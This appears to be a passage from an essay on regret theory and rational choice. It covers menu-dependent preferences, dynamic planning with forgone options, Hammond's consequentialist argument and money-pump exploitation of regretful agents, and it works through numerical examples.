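In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a guest at a dinner party would like an apple. She politely takes nothing if only one is left in the bowl, but takes one if two are left. Her preference between that apple and nothing depends on whether a second apple is available, which violates contraction consistency. She faces no uncertainty and expects no regret. She just doesn't want to deprive someone else of the last apple, and under Broome's test we can distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two.

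Another of Sen's examples works differently, because the options you are offered give you information. An acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. Then he offers you a choice between tea and cocaine, and you decide to stay at home because you now think the visit is more likely to be unpleasant. Suppose that tea is worth 5 to you if the visit is pleasant and −10 if it isn't, and that staying at home is worth 0. If the chance of an unpleasant visit is 5 per cent, the expected utility of going is 4.25. If the offer of cocaine raises that chance to 60 per cent, it is −4. You maximise expected utility both times, with the same utilities but different probabilities.

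We can tell the two kinds of case apart by supposing that a random device had picked the menu. You would then learn nothing about your acquaintance from the cocaine on it, and you should prefer tea again. The guest, however, would still leave the last apple. Regret is like the apple case, because the diner who stays at home when the restaurant adds chicken would still wish she had ordered it, even if the kitchen had chosen the menu at random.

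Sen's examples refute the general claim that a reasonable person's ranking of two options can never depend on a third. They don't directly support letting regret count, because the reasons in them are politeness and evidence, which hardly anyone disputes. Someone who thinks regret over a fair draw is pointless can accept all of Sen's conclusions about apples and tea.

### Ahmed's stability criterion

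The philosopher Arif Ahmed tries to define rational choice without judging anyone's reasons. In a paper with the same title as Sugden's survey, he proposes that a choice is irrational when we could talk the chooser out of it using only her own preferences. He calls choices that survive such arguments dialectically stable.

In his example, you would take one glass of wine if you could choose directly from none, one and two, but between any two of these amounts you would take the larger. At a party, someone offers you a glass and, if you accept it, offers you a second. If you refuse the first you get none, and if you accept it you go on to drink two. You can't end up with one glass, although it was available and is the amount you would choose from all three. If the host had offered beforehand to limit you to one glass, you would have had a reason to accept, even though only your own choices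 prevented you from stopping at one.

The formal condition uses a decision tree T with no chance events. Let T\* be the set of all the outcomes in the tree, C(T\*) the outcomes you would accept if you could choose directly from that set, and C\*(T) the outcomes you might reach by making your usual choice at each step. You are rational if and only if

C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*) for every tree T.

So you never end up with something you would have rejected at the outset. In the wine example, C(T\*) contains only the option of one glass, while C\*(T) contains the option of no glasses, the option of two, or both options.

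The condition does not require transitivity. Suppose someone will accept one unit of pain for $2, and another for another $2, but won't accept two units at once for $4. She prefers $4 with two units to $2 with one, $2 with one to nothing, and nothing to $4 with two. If we offer her the $2 trade twice, she ends up with one of the two painful options, and she prefers another option to the one she gets. But if she would have been willing to choose either of them from all three options, this need not trouble her, because she got something she was willing to take. Jane can satisfy the condition too, as long as she never gives up £10.01 to choose later between £10 and the gamble.

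Both are willing to accept more than one option from the full menu, but someone who always accepts exactly one has much less freedom. Suppose she would choose only x from a menu, but would choose y from a smaller menu that still contains x. We can offer her a tree in which she either takes one of the options missing from the smaller menu or goes on to choose from the smaller menu. She can't end up with x, because she would choose y if she went on, so she violates Ahmed's condition. To satisfy it, she must satisfy contraction consistency, and as we saw earlier, an agent who always picks exactly one act and satisfies contraction consistency has a ranking.

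Loomes and Sugden's agent usually has a single best act in each menu, because exact ties between scores are rare. With equal action weights, she chooses only A2 from the full menu of three. Suppose she is offered A3 or a later choice between A1 and A2, and the draw comes after her last choice, so that we can treat the acts themselves as outcomes. If she turns down A3, she then picks A1. Either way, she doesn't get A2, the act she would have chosen from all three. Ahmed's criterion rules out her cycle, although it permits cycles in general.

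She could answer that when she reaches the choice between A1 and A2, she may still be thinking about A3, which she has just turned down. If A3 still counts as a rejected act, she will choose A2 and get what she wanted. Ahmed's choice function rules this out, because it assigns the same choice to a node however the agent got there. She could also deny that wanting A2 when A3 is available commits her to wanting it when A3 is gone. If she sincerely thinks so, we haven't talked her out of anything, and our being able to do so was supposed to be the mark of irrationality.

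### Hidden preferences

Sugden points out in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005) that economists usually treat each person's preferences as her own standard of value. That standard is hard to apply when her choices depend on context. Many behavioural economists have responded by supposing that she has underlying preferences that don't depend on context, and that her choices reveal them only imperfectly. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (2015), Sugden argues that psychology gives no support for this assumption.

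He considers people who choose today between a Mars bar and an apple for delivery in a week. They are more likely to pick the Mars bar if they are hungry now, although their present hunger doesn't affect how hungry they will be next week. This is probably because hunger draws their attention to the Mars bar's advantages. To find their underlying preference, we would have to know how much attention each attribute deserves. We can't just give every attribute equal attention, because we could count slimness and health as one attribute or as two. And defining the correct amount of attention as whatever produces the person's true preference would be circular.

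Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, describes the view he rejects as a model of an inner agent who is perfectly rational but can deal with the world only through an error-prone psychological shell. He finds no account of how this agent reasons its way to a complete set of preferences. If correct reasoning would not settle Jane's choice, the framing may still decide what she takes after we have removed every error.

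A natural objection, from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, is that people often make decisions they wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. It seems reasonable to ask what they would have chosen under those conditions. The objection is convincing when the mistake is plain, as when a shopper misreads a price, but less so for the hungry chooser, who can know everything about both snacks and still have to decide how much each attribute matters.

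Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker (2001) also object that observed inconsistencies prove that biases are present. They fit a model of choice with a utility function, loss aversion and distorted probabilities, then remove the last two, which leaves an expected utility maximiser. Sugden (2022) replies in *Debiasing or regularisation?* that many orderings satisfy the axioms, that an inconsistent person acts on none of them, and that expected utility theory doesn't identify one of them as hers.

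Sugden illustrates the problem with a choice between a prize of €100 for certain and an even chance of €250. You can think of both as gains, or you can think of the €100 as already yours and ask whether to risk losing it for an even chance of gaining another €150. The gamble looks better when you think of both as gains, but Sugden thinks it is a mistake to ask which view reveals what you truly prefer.

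Bleichrodt and his colleagues have a better reply than their appeal to proof. They attribute a person's inconsistent answers to the survey rather than to her, and would ideally ask her in an interview to reconsider them. If people then settled on the same answer whichever way the question was first asked, that would be some evidence of a stable preference, though they might also have formed it during the interview. Kahneman and Tversky likewise expected people to correct their departures from expected utility when they could. But Kahneman later rejected a similar argument from the economist Charles Plott, as Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*.

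Another objection is practical, and Sugden largely accepts it. A health service has to compare treatments, and it can't do so with inconsistent valuations. He thinks it may reasonably adjust people's answers until they are consistent, provided it presents this as a decision about public policy and doesn't claim to have discovered what patients really want.

Regret theory contains something that looks like a hidden preference. Choiceless utility doesn't depend on the menu, so an economist could treat it as the agent's true standard of value by keeping C and setting R to zero, much as Bleichrodt and his colleagues remove loss aversion. The agent with the three-act cycle would then be indifferent among all three acts. If regret is self-inflicted harm, that may be good advice about the person she should try to become. But it doesn't describe what she prefers now, because she will feel the regret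 and would rather avoid it.

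## How a regretful agent plans over time

The agent with the three-act cycle had a reply to Ahmed's criticism. After turning down A3, she may still be thinking about it when she chooses between A1 and A2. Loomes and Sugden's formula covers only a single choice from one menu, so we can't use it to work out whether she will. In a sequence of choices, the menu shrinks as she goes, so the theory needs a rule for forgone options, the acts she could have chosen earlier but no longer can.

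### Three agents in one tree

Suppose three agents value money and feel regret in the same way, and give equal weight to every act they compare. The pairwise agent compares only the two acts now before her. The forward-looking agent compares every act she can still reach. The full-menu agent compares every act she could reach at the start, including those she has given up, though she can choose only from those that remain.

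Each agent first chooses between A2 and A3. If she takes A3, she keeps it. If she takes A2, she may then swap it for A1. She knows all this in advance, and she learns nothing new between choices because the draw comes after her last one. We use the scores calculated earlier for pairs and for the full menu.

| Agent | A2 or A3? | Keep A2 or swap it for A1? | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | A2 (11.0 against 1.0) | Swaps (8.4 against 3.6) | A1 |
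| Forward-looking | A2 (7.3, against 6.2 for A3 and 4.5 for A1) | Swaps (8.4 against 3.6) | A1 |
| Full-menu | A2 (7.3, against 6.2 for A3 and 4.5 for A1) | Keeps A2 (7.3 against 4.5) | A2 |

The forward-looking agent abandons her plan. At the start she plans to take A2 and keep it, mainly because A2 compares so well with A3. Once A3 is gone, she compares A2 only with A1, and A2 does worse. She has learned nothing and her tastes haven't changed, yet she ends up with A1, which scored lowest at the start. The pairwise agent also ends up with A1, but she had no plan to abandon.

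These two agents can also end up with different options. Suppose the first choice is between A1 and A2, and A3 is offered later as a swap. The pairwise agent takes A1 and keeps it, while the forward-looking agent takes A2 and keeps it, as she planned.

Economists call a planner naive if she assumes that she will follow her plan, and sophisticated if she predicts her later choices and picks the best plan she will actually carry out. A sophisticated agent knows that taking A2 means ending up with A1, so she compares A3 with A1 and takes A3 by 11.4 to 0.6. Hammond found in a 1976 paper, summarised on the University of Warwick page, that under some special assumptions the planners' choices fit a preference relation only if both kinds of planner choose alike. Here they choose differently, and the naive agent gets A1 while the sophisticated one gets A3.

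The forward-looking agent's psychology is also odd. Suppose she swaps A2 for A1 and the draw then produces state 3, in which A3 would have paid 15. She turned A3 down a few minutes ago, so it would be surprising if she felt no regret about it. If she does feel regret, her calculation at the swap left some of it out. Loomes and Sugden's defence of letting regret count covers only people who predict their regret accurately, so it covers her only if she doesn't regret missing out on options she could no longer choose.

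### The student who plans to study tomorrow

Minimax regret raises the same problem. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) distinguish the menu of plans the agent can still carry out from the menu of plans against which she measures her regret. In a single choice, the two menus are the same. They note that earlier work had usually left forgone options out of both menus without comment.

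Their example is a student with an exam in two days. Her payoffs combine the fun of playing with how well she does relative to her classmates. Halpern and Leung state them as inequalities, which the following figures satisfy:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 2 | 8 | 8 |

She plans to play today and study tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, the best available result in a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. Her largest regret is then 4 if she studies and 2 if she plays, so she plays again. If she keeps the plan in the comparison, her largest regret is still 6 if she studies and 8 if she plays, so she studies.

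Halpern and Leung prove the general result that an agent who minimises regret against a fixed menu, and learns nothing along the way, never has to abandon a plan. Each plan's score is fixed because the comparison menu is fixed, so a plan with the best score among all the plans still has the best score among those that remain. The same reasoning applies to our full-menu agent.

It also requires forgone options to keep their full weight. Halpern and Leung suggest that options forgone recently might deserve more weight than those forgone long ago. If A3 has w times the weight of an option that is still available, the full-menu agent keeps A2 as long as 3.6 + 11.0w ≥ 8.4 + 0.6w, or w is at least about 0.46. A long enough delay before the swap could therefore lead her to abandon her plan.

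An agent who ignores forgone options can't avoid the problem by choosing more carefully at the later stage. Suppose she can go left and then choose between (1, 2) and (2.1, 1), where the numbers are her utilities in two states. If the alternative to going left is (3, 0), she minimizes her maximum regret by planning on (2.1, 1). If the alternative is (0, 3), she does so by planning on (1, 2). Once she has gone left, the two trees look the same to her, so she makes the same choice in both and breaks her plan in one of them.

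### When news arrives

Counting forgone options is not enough if the agent learns something partway through and lacks a single probability for each state. An urn like Daniel Ellsberg's shows why. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is blue, the game ends with no prize. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball isn't blue, then bets on red or green for a prize worth 10.

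Before the draw, a plan to bet on green has an expected regret of 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, whatever the proportion of green balls. A plan to bet on red has an expected regret of up to 6.7, if all 60 unknown balls are green, so she plans to bet on green. Suppose she then hears that the ball isn't blue, and revises each possible probability separately. Betting on green now has an expected regret of up to 10, because the ball is certainly red if there are no green balls. Betting on red still has an expected regret of at most 6.7, so she switches to red, although no option has disappeared.

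Halpern and Leung's weighted probabilities help here. Their updating rule lowers the weight of a possible composition of the urn if it made the news unlikely. With no green balls, the chance of drawing a ball that isn't blue was only one in three, so that case now has a third of the weight of the case in which all 60 are green. The largest weighted regrets are again 3.3 for green and 6.7 for red, so she keeps to her plan.

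This doesn't prevent every reversal, because in other trees the worst case after one piece of news and the worst case after another may come from different probabilities. Halpern and Leung therefore look for separable beliefs, those that let the agent calculate a plan's worst regret today from its worst regrets after each possible piece of news. If her beliefs are separable and the comparison menu is fixed, she never abandons a plan.

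They also adapt a condition called rectangularity, which Epstein and Schneider introduced for a different cautious rule. Roughly, if one probability in the agent's set gives the chance of the news and another gives the chances after it, their combination must also be in the set. Adding these combinations can conflict with what the agent knows. In the unweighted version of the urn, one member of the set makes it certain that the ball isn't blue, and another makes it certain that a ball that isn't blue is red. Combining them makes red certain, though she knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. With that combination in the set, she would plan to bet on red from the start, so she would be consistent only by ignoring what she knows about the number of red balls.

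Ignoring forgone options is more restrictive still. As Halpern and Leung report, Hayashi showed that the agent then keeps to her plans only if she has a single probability for each state at every stage after the first, which makes her an expected utility maximiser from then on. A theorem of Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton requires this of anyone who keeps to her plans, if her preference between betting on two events doesn't depend on the prizes. But Halpern and Leung show that a regret minimiser can violate that assumption.

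Such results rely on the principle of dynamic consistency. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments formalise this principle wrongly, and that a better formalisation removes its conflict with departures from expected utility.

Loomes and Sugden's agent handles new information more easily, because she has a single probability for each state. If she measures regret against a fixed menu, a plan's score is a sum over states. When she learns that some states are ruled out, she drops them from the sum and the rest keep the same proportions, so the best plan stays best.

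### The selves she might have been

In the trees so far, the option the agent forgoes would have led to no further choices. In real life, forgone options usually would have. Someone who studied economics instead of philosophy can't say what she missed until she knows which career she would have chosen after studying philosophy.

*Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) extends regret theory to an agent who chooses twice and looks back once, at the end. She compares what she got with her best estimate of what she would have got if she had chosen differently, and regret hurts her more than an equal amount of rejoicing pleases her. She may regret either decision, so her total regret is a weighted sum of her regrets about each.

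When a regretful agent makes a later decision, her regret about the earlier one is not yet settled. Suppose she put money into a risky project and then hears bad news about it. She will certainly regret having started the project if she abandons it, but it may still pay off and vindicate her if she continues. An expected utility maximiser would consider only what each course is likely to pay from here on.

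To work out her regret, the agent also has to predict what she would have gone on to do had she chosen differently. Krähmer and Stone treat this as a game between her possible selves. In a regret equilibrium, each self does what is best for it given what it expects the others to do, and these expectations are correct.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how much can depend on the prediction. A woman became a consultant but could have become a lawyer. In either job, working hard lowers her payoff by 6 and raises it by 10 if she has talent. She has an even chance of being talented, and she will find out afterwards. Hard work is therefore worth −1 on average, and without regret she would not work hard. The example then adds regret equal to the square of the amount by which her payoff falls short of what she would have had as a lawyer, with no rejoicing and no separate regret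 about the effort itself.

| The consultant | The lawyer would have worked hard | The lawyer would have idled |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard | −1 | −19 |
| Idles | −8 | 0 |

She works hard as a consultant if she believes she would have worked hard as a lawyer, and idles if she believes she would have idled. Had she become a lawyer, she would have reasoned the same way about consulting, so either belief can be part of an equilibrium. Her talent and tastes are the same in both cases, and whether she is diligent or lazy depends on how hard she believes she would have worked in the other career.

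The model also predicts two opposite patterns when someone faces the same choice twice. Suppose an investor must pick one of two investments now and again next year, and will learn exactly how an investment performed only if she picks it. If next year's stake is small, she may stay with her original choice even after bad news, because switching would show her what she had missed. If the stakes are equal, she may switch to the investment she turned down. If she would also have switched after starting with the other investment, she would have held each for one year either way, so she has nothing to regret.

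The student with the exam compares herself with every plan she could have made, including plans she would not have kept, whereas Krähmer and Stone's agent compares herself only with what she believes she would have done. The second comparison seems closer to how people think about their past, but the consultant can't learn from experience how hard she would have worked as a lawyer. Krähmer and Stone accept that experience can't justify the assumption of equilibrium here, and they mention that people may choose flattering beliefs about their other selves.

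### Hammond's argument

Hammond's consequentialist argument concludes that no rational agent can be regretful in a way that expected utility theory fails to capture. It has three main premises, which Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates:

1. Any tree. The agent has some way of behaving in every finite decision tree, whatever mixture of choices, lotteries and uncertain events it contains.
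2. Fresh start. At each point in a tree, she behaves as she would if the tree began there.
3. Shape. The consequences she may end up with depend only on which consequences she could have reached, and not on how the tree arranges them. They are the ones she would accept if she could choose directly from the whole set.

To derive an ordering, suppose that she prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and that she would take x if she could choose directly from all three. Suppose also that she faces a tree where she either takes y or goes on to choose between x and z. By the fresh-start premise, she would choose z if she went on. She therefore can't end up with x, although it was available, and this violates the shape premise. If she would instead take y or z from the full menu, a similar tree leads to the same violation.

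She can't avoid the problem by accepting all three options from the full menu, as she could under Ahmed's criterion, because Hammond also requires that every option she would have accepted be one she might end up with, and in this tree she can't end up with x. The resulting preferences are complete and transitive.

Independence needs a lottery. Let p, q and r be lotteries, and let α be a probability greater than 0 and less than 1. In one tree, chance moves first. With probability α the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise she gets r. By the fresh-start premise, she chooses p if she prefers p to q. In another tree, she chooses at once between two mixtures, one of p and r and the other of q and r. Both trees put the same two mixtures within her reach, so by the shape premise she must choose the same one in each. She therefore prefers p to q if and only if she prefers

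αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r.

In the Allais example, suppose that before she chooses, someone tells her whether her ticket is among the first 34. If it is, she faces the same decision whether the other 66 tickets pay $2,400 or nothing, so a fresh start requires the same choice in both cases. The shape premise extends this requirement to someone who must choose before she hears anything, so she can't take the safe option in one case and the risky option in the other.

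The same argument, with an uncertain event in place of the lottery, gives the sure-thing principle, and adding continuity then leads to expected utility. The chances in the tree must all be positive, because otherwise the argument would imply that no consequence is worse than any other. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that his early work could not treat zero-probability events satisfactorily, and he replaces ordinary probabilities with a richer kind of number to deal with them.

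The two agents reject different premises. The forward-looking agent accepts the fresh-start premise, since she ignores the earlier part of the tree. But she violates the shape premise, because she takes A2 when choosing directly from all three acts and gets A1 in the two-stage tree. The full-menu agent gets A2 either way. She rejects the fresh-start premise, because she keeps A2 at a point where she would have taken A1 if the tree had begun there.

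### Machina and McClennen against the fresh start

The economist Mark Machina (1989) attacked the fresh-start premise in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a survey of the debate. He describes it as cutting the tree at the present choice, discarding the rest, and applying the agent's original preferences to what is left. That is harmless for an expected utility maximiser, who evaluates each branch separately. But an agent who departs from expected utility denies that the branches are separate, so cutting her tree assumes what the argument should prove. On Machina's view, a risk she has borne is gone in the sense that she has consumed it, and it may still affect what she wants next.

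Halpern and Leung make a similar point about ordinary consumption. If preferences depend only on what a person currently knows, someone who prefers one apple to two oranges must still prefer the apple after eating five apples.

Snipping causes trouble for a hospital with one kidney and two equally deserving patients, Ann and Bob. The hospital tosses a coin, and Bob wins. If it then ignores the toss, as snipping requires, it still has one kidney and two equal claims, so it has a reason to toss again. It can stop only by remembering that Ann has had her chance, which most people would think reasonable. Regret over a forgone option is a more controversial reason for looking back, but if looking back is sometimes reasonable, snipping can't be a general requirement of rationality.

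The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different way of rejecting the premise in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and then carries it out because she chose it, even if she would choose differently in a tree that began at the later point. His main argument is practical. In our tree, a resolute version of the forward-looking agent gets A2, which scored 7.3 at the start. The sophisticated version gets A3, which scored 6.2, because she can't trust herself to keep A2.

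A resolute chooser acts as the full-menu agent does, but she needs an additional reason to do so. When the swap comes, the full-menu agent still minds having given up A3, so she prefers A2. If the resolute chooser no longer minds, A1 is now worth 8.4 to her and A2 only 3.6, so she has to treat the plan itself as a reason to choose A2 even though she prefers A1. McClennen can point out that agents who don't do this end up with worse plans. A critic can answer that this gives her a reason to want to be resolute before the swap, but no reason to choose A2 once the swap comes.

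### Hammond's replies

Hammond denies that his argument depends on the agent keeping to her plans. In the 2022 paper, he allows her to revise her plan at every point, and says that inconsistent plans are irrelevant because only her actual moves have consequences. He also has a reason to want plans left open, since no decision tree can include everything that might happen, and an agent who kept rigidly to her first plan would do badly when something unforeseen happened.

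This is a fair reply to anyone who values sticking to plans for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the full-menu agent. Hammond's definition makes behaviour at each point a function of the remaining part of the tree. The fresh start is therefore built into the notation, which can't represent an agent whose behaviour depends on forgone options. In a 2014 chapter, *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Horst Zank follow the economist Robin Cubitt in asking how far ordering, independence and the sure-thing principle can be derived from more basic axioms about behaviour in trees. Separating the assumptions makes it easier to see which one a critic rejects, though it doesn't give her a reason to accept it.

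Hammond's 2022 paper also presents the argument as one about avoiding regret. (A 2026 forum post quotes him as regarding the paper as an advance on the 1988 original, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*.) He borrows Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, since the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend that much on a radio. Hammond means regret over a mistake of this kind, which the man could have foreseen, and not the pain of bad luck.

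The fresh start is convincing here because paying for the car doesn't make the radio more enjoyable. Turning down A3 is different if it changes how the agent will feel about the act she ends up with.

Hammond replies that regret in Loomes and Sugden's sense is already part of the consequence. On this view, A2 after turning down A3 is a different consequence from A2 when A3 was never on offer, so the full-menu agent may satisfy both the fresh-start and the shape premise. But her case then conflicts with the any-tree premise, for the reason Sugden gave against fine outcomes in Savage's theory. Hammond needs trees that combine consequences freely, and no tree can give her "6 not 15" unless she could have had 15. To show that her choices cycle, he would need a tree that offered her the same consequences without ever including A3, and no such tree exists.

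## Whether a regretful agent can be exploited

Even if no decision tree can show that the full-menu agent is inconsistent, a trader might still be able to take her money. Someone who pays for a thing she could have kept for free seems to have gone wrong by her own standards, whether or not she accepts transitivity. *Money-Pump Arguments* retells the earliest example, from 1955, in which a dean can offer a new professor three contracts, and the professor's preferences among them form a cycle. The professor pays the dean $20 for each switch to a contract he prefers. After three switches, the professor has his original contract again and has lost $60.

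### Three swaps and three fees

The agent with the three-act cycle can lose money in the same way if she considers only the two acts in front of her. She starts with A1, the sure 6, and a trader offers to swap it for A3 for a fee e. A3 less the fee gives her 6 + e less than A1 in states 1 and 2, and 9 − e more in state 3. She accepts as long as

0.4 × Q(9 − e) − 0.6 × Q(6 + e) > 0,

which holds for any fee up to about 0.695. The same calculation gives the most she would pay for the other two swaps:

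| Swap | Highest fee |
|---|---|
| A1 for A3 | 0.695 |
| A3 for A2 | 1.039 |
| A2 for A1 | 0.449 |

A full round can cost her up to about 2.18 and leaves her holding A1 again. The fees she has already paid don't change her preferences, because her regret depends only on differences and C is linear. If the trader charges 0.4 a swap, five rounds cost her 6, which is what A1 is worth.

### What the trader has to hide

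Loomes and Sugden answered this in 1982. The agent's preference for A3 over A1 means only that she would choose A3 if those were the only acts available. But the trader has three acts to offer, and her pairwise preferences don't apply to a choice from three. If she knows that all three are available, she chooses A2, which has the highest score in the full menu, and keeps it. To keep her trading, the trader must persuade her at each swap that only two acts are feasible, even though each new offer shows that his previous claim was false.

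Being deceived doesn't show that an agent's preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts a similar condition, that the agent must know in advance which offers she will face. Otherwise, a trader who knows more than she does may be able to exploit her even if she is perfectly rational.

The answer works better against many rounds than against one. The trader can complete the first round without lying, as long as he doesn't reveal what he will offer next. When he finally offers to swap A2 for A1, he can truthfully say that A3 is no longer available. He has to break his word only to start a second round, when A3 becomes available again.

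Loomes and Sugden's later result, published in 1987, has the same limit. It shows that the agent avoids an endless cycle and bankruptcy, but does not rule out a small loss. Gustafsson agrees with the philosopher Frederic Schick that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to count as exploitation.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, defend some cyclic choices with an example about runners. Runner A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A gambler should therefore back A against B, B against C, and C against A. If she has backed A against B, she won't pay to move her bet to C, who isn't in the race. She might pay to have C replace B and to back C instead, because her chance of winning would rise from 0.55 to 0.65. She would then have the best bet available,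 so she wouldn't pay for another change.

They say that a regretful agent resists the pump for similar reasons, but the comparison is imperfect. The best of the six combinations in the earlier table is A3 with A1 rejected, worth 11.4, and the agent would like to stop there, as the gambler does. But when the gambler refuses an offer, she still has the same race to bet on. If our agent refuses to swap A3 for A2, she has rejected A2, and A3 with A2 rejected is worth only 1.0 to her. A2 with A3 rejected is worth 11.0, so she swaps.

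If she remembers A3 after it is gone, she keeps A2 when the trader offers A1 again, as the full-menu agent did.

### A tree for an agent who looks ahead

Suppose the trader announces all his offers in advance and charges only one fee, 0.1 for the final swap of A2 for A1. An agent who predicts her own choices knows that she would make that swap, so taking A2 would leave her with A1 less 0.1. She prefers A3 to that, so she swaps A1 for A3, stops, and pays nothing.

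Many philosophers concluded that foresight protects cyclic agents. But Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works on an agent with foresight, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the Upfront Money Pump. The trader asks for his fee at the start, in return for going away. We can build one for our agent by giving her A2 to begin with:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
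| Pay 0.1 to end the trading | She has A2 less 0.1 | He offers A3 |
| Swap A2 for A3 | She has A3 | He offers A1 |
| Swap A2 for A1 | She has A1 | She keeps A2 |

The agent knows the whole tree, she can keep A2 without paying by refusing every offer, and the draw takes place after the trading. We solve the tree backwards from the last offer for the three agents of the previous section. All three now predict their own later choices, and they still give equal weight to every act they compare.

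| Agent | Offer of A1 | Offer of A3 | Offer to end the trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Swaps (A1 8.4, A2 3.6) | Swaps (A3 11.4, A1 0.6) | Pays (A2 less 0.1 10.5, A3 1.4) |
| Forward-looking | Swaps (A1 8.4, A2 3.6) | Swaps (A3 6.2, A1 4.5) | Pays (A2 less 0.1 6.5, A3 4.6) |
| Full-menu | Refuses (A2 6.9, A1 6.0) | Refuses (A2 6.9, A3 4.6) | Refuses (A2 6.9, A2 less 0.1 6.5) |

The pairwise and forward-looking agents pay the fee because each sees that she would end up with A3 if she refused, and she prefers A2 less the fee to A3. The pairwise agent would pay up to 1.04, and the forward-looking agent up to about 0.44. The full-menu agent keeps A2 and pays nothing. She gives each act the same score throughout the tree, so she ends up with the highest-scoring act, and A2 always scores higher than A2 less a fee.

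The other two agents lose money here because they predict their later choices. If they didn't, they would refuse to pay, refuse A3, and then swap A2 for A1 without losing anything. In the simple pump, predicting their choices prevents the loss. Even if they know every offer in advance, they complete the cycle and pay 0.1 unless they also predict how they will choose. The full-menu agent doesn't pay in either pump.

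Backward reasoning can be questionable when it relies on what someone would do after making a mistake, since she might then have no reason to trust herself. Gustafsson avoids this difficulty by having the predicted choice end the tree at once. If our agent reached the offer of A1 without having made a mistake, she would take it. But she prefers A3 to A1, so she would have been wrong to refuse A3, and she therefore can't reach the offer of A1 without a mistake. Similarly, if she reached the offer of A3 without a mistake, she would take it, so she would have been wrong to refuse A2 less 0.1. Given her preferences, paying at the start is the only choice that involves no mistake.

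The trader can also charge much more. Gustafsson describes a longer tree in which an agent pays over $1,000,000 for something she could have kept for free, provided that small uniform gains don't change her preferences, a condition our pairwise agent meets. Suppose the trader plans fifteen successive offers that go round the cycle, each costing 0.4 more in total than the next. The last is A1 for 0.4, the one before it is A3 for 0.8, and the one before that is A2 for 1.2. She always prefers accepting an offer to waiting for the next, so she accepts the first and pays 6 to keep A2.

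### A pump without a cycle

An agent can be vulnerable to exploitation even if her pairwise preferences are transitive. The minimax regret agent from the earlier example chooses b = (8, 4) over a = (0, 10), but chooses a when c = (−5, 15) is also available. In pairwise choices, she prefers b to both a and c and is indifferent between a and c, so there is no cycle.

Suppose she holds a, ignores forgone options and predicts her later choice. The trader lets her pay 1 to keep a and end the trading, or swap it for c. If she does neither, he will offer her b, which she will take because only a and b will be left. At the start, c is still available, and the largest regret is 9 for a less the fee, 11 for b and 13 for c. She therefore pays 1 to keep a, which she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

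The trader needs c on the menu even though she never takes it. Without c, b would have a largest regret of only 6, and she would wait for b instead of paying. So a forward-looking agent can be exploited because her ranking of two acts changes as the menu shrinks, and a cycle is only one way for this to happen. If she measured regret against the original menu throughout, she would keep a and pay nothing.

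### Two values for the same ending

In the tree with three offers, the pairwise agent assigns A3 two different values. When the trader asks for his fee, she compares A3 with A2 less 0.1 and values it at 1.4. When he offers her A3, she compares it with A1 and values it at 11.4. Both values are for the same future, in which she refuses to pay, takes A3 and then sees the draw. She will have only one set of feelings in that future, so at least one of the values is wrong. The forward-looking agent makes the same kind of mistake on a smaller scale, with values of 4.6 and 6.2.

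An agent who predicts her regret accurately, as Loomes and Sugden's defence requires, gives one value to each way the trading can end. By reasoning backwards, she reaches the ending she values most, so she never ends up with something worse, counting her feelings, than she could have had. An agent who quickly forgets rejected acts is as safe from exploitation as the full-menu agent if she predicts how quickly she will forget them.

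The money pump therefore exploits only agents who apply regret theory's formula afresh at each choice, as if they no longer had feelings about earlier offers. If they do still have those feelings, they have made a false prediction, which even Hume would allow reason to correct.

### Whether the fault lies in the preferences

A critic could object that the pairwise agent does nothing wrong by paying, since she can't make her later self refuse A1 and so can't keep A2 for free. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given her preferences, but he is criticizing the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't rely on her later self. He also thinks it doesn't matter that she is unlikely to meet such a trader, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which situations she happens to face.

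The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised a different objection, which Gustafsson discusses. In a pump of this kind, we may be judging the agent by two standards at once: how well she does by her preferences over everything available at the start, and how well she does at each point by her preferences over what is left. When the trader offers A1, the forward-looking agent can't satisfy both, because keeping A2 scores higher by the first standard and swapping scores higher by the second.

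Gustafsson replies that an agent who is bound to violate one of the two standards is irrational, which is what he set out to show. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem. The reply succeeds only if both standards are requirements of reason. The forward-looking agent could give up the initial standard, but she would then have to say nothing is wrong with knowingly paying for what she could have had for free. The full-menu agent keeps both standards, because she uses the same scores at the start and at the end.

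McClennen's resolute chooser would plan to keep A2 and refuse every offer. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six ways of being resolute and argues against all of them as replies to the pump. If she refuses A1 while preferring it, she acts against a preference that already reflects everything she cares about. If she changes her preferences when she adopts the plan, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to discredit. Neither criticism applies to the full-menu agent, who refuses A1 because she still prefers A2.

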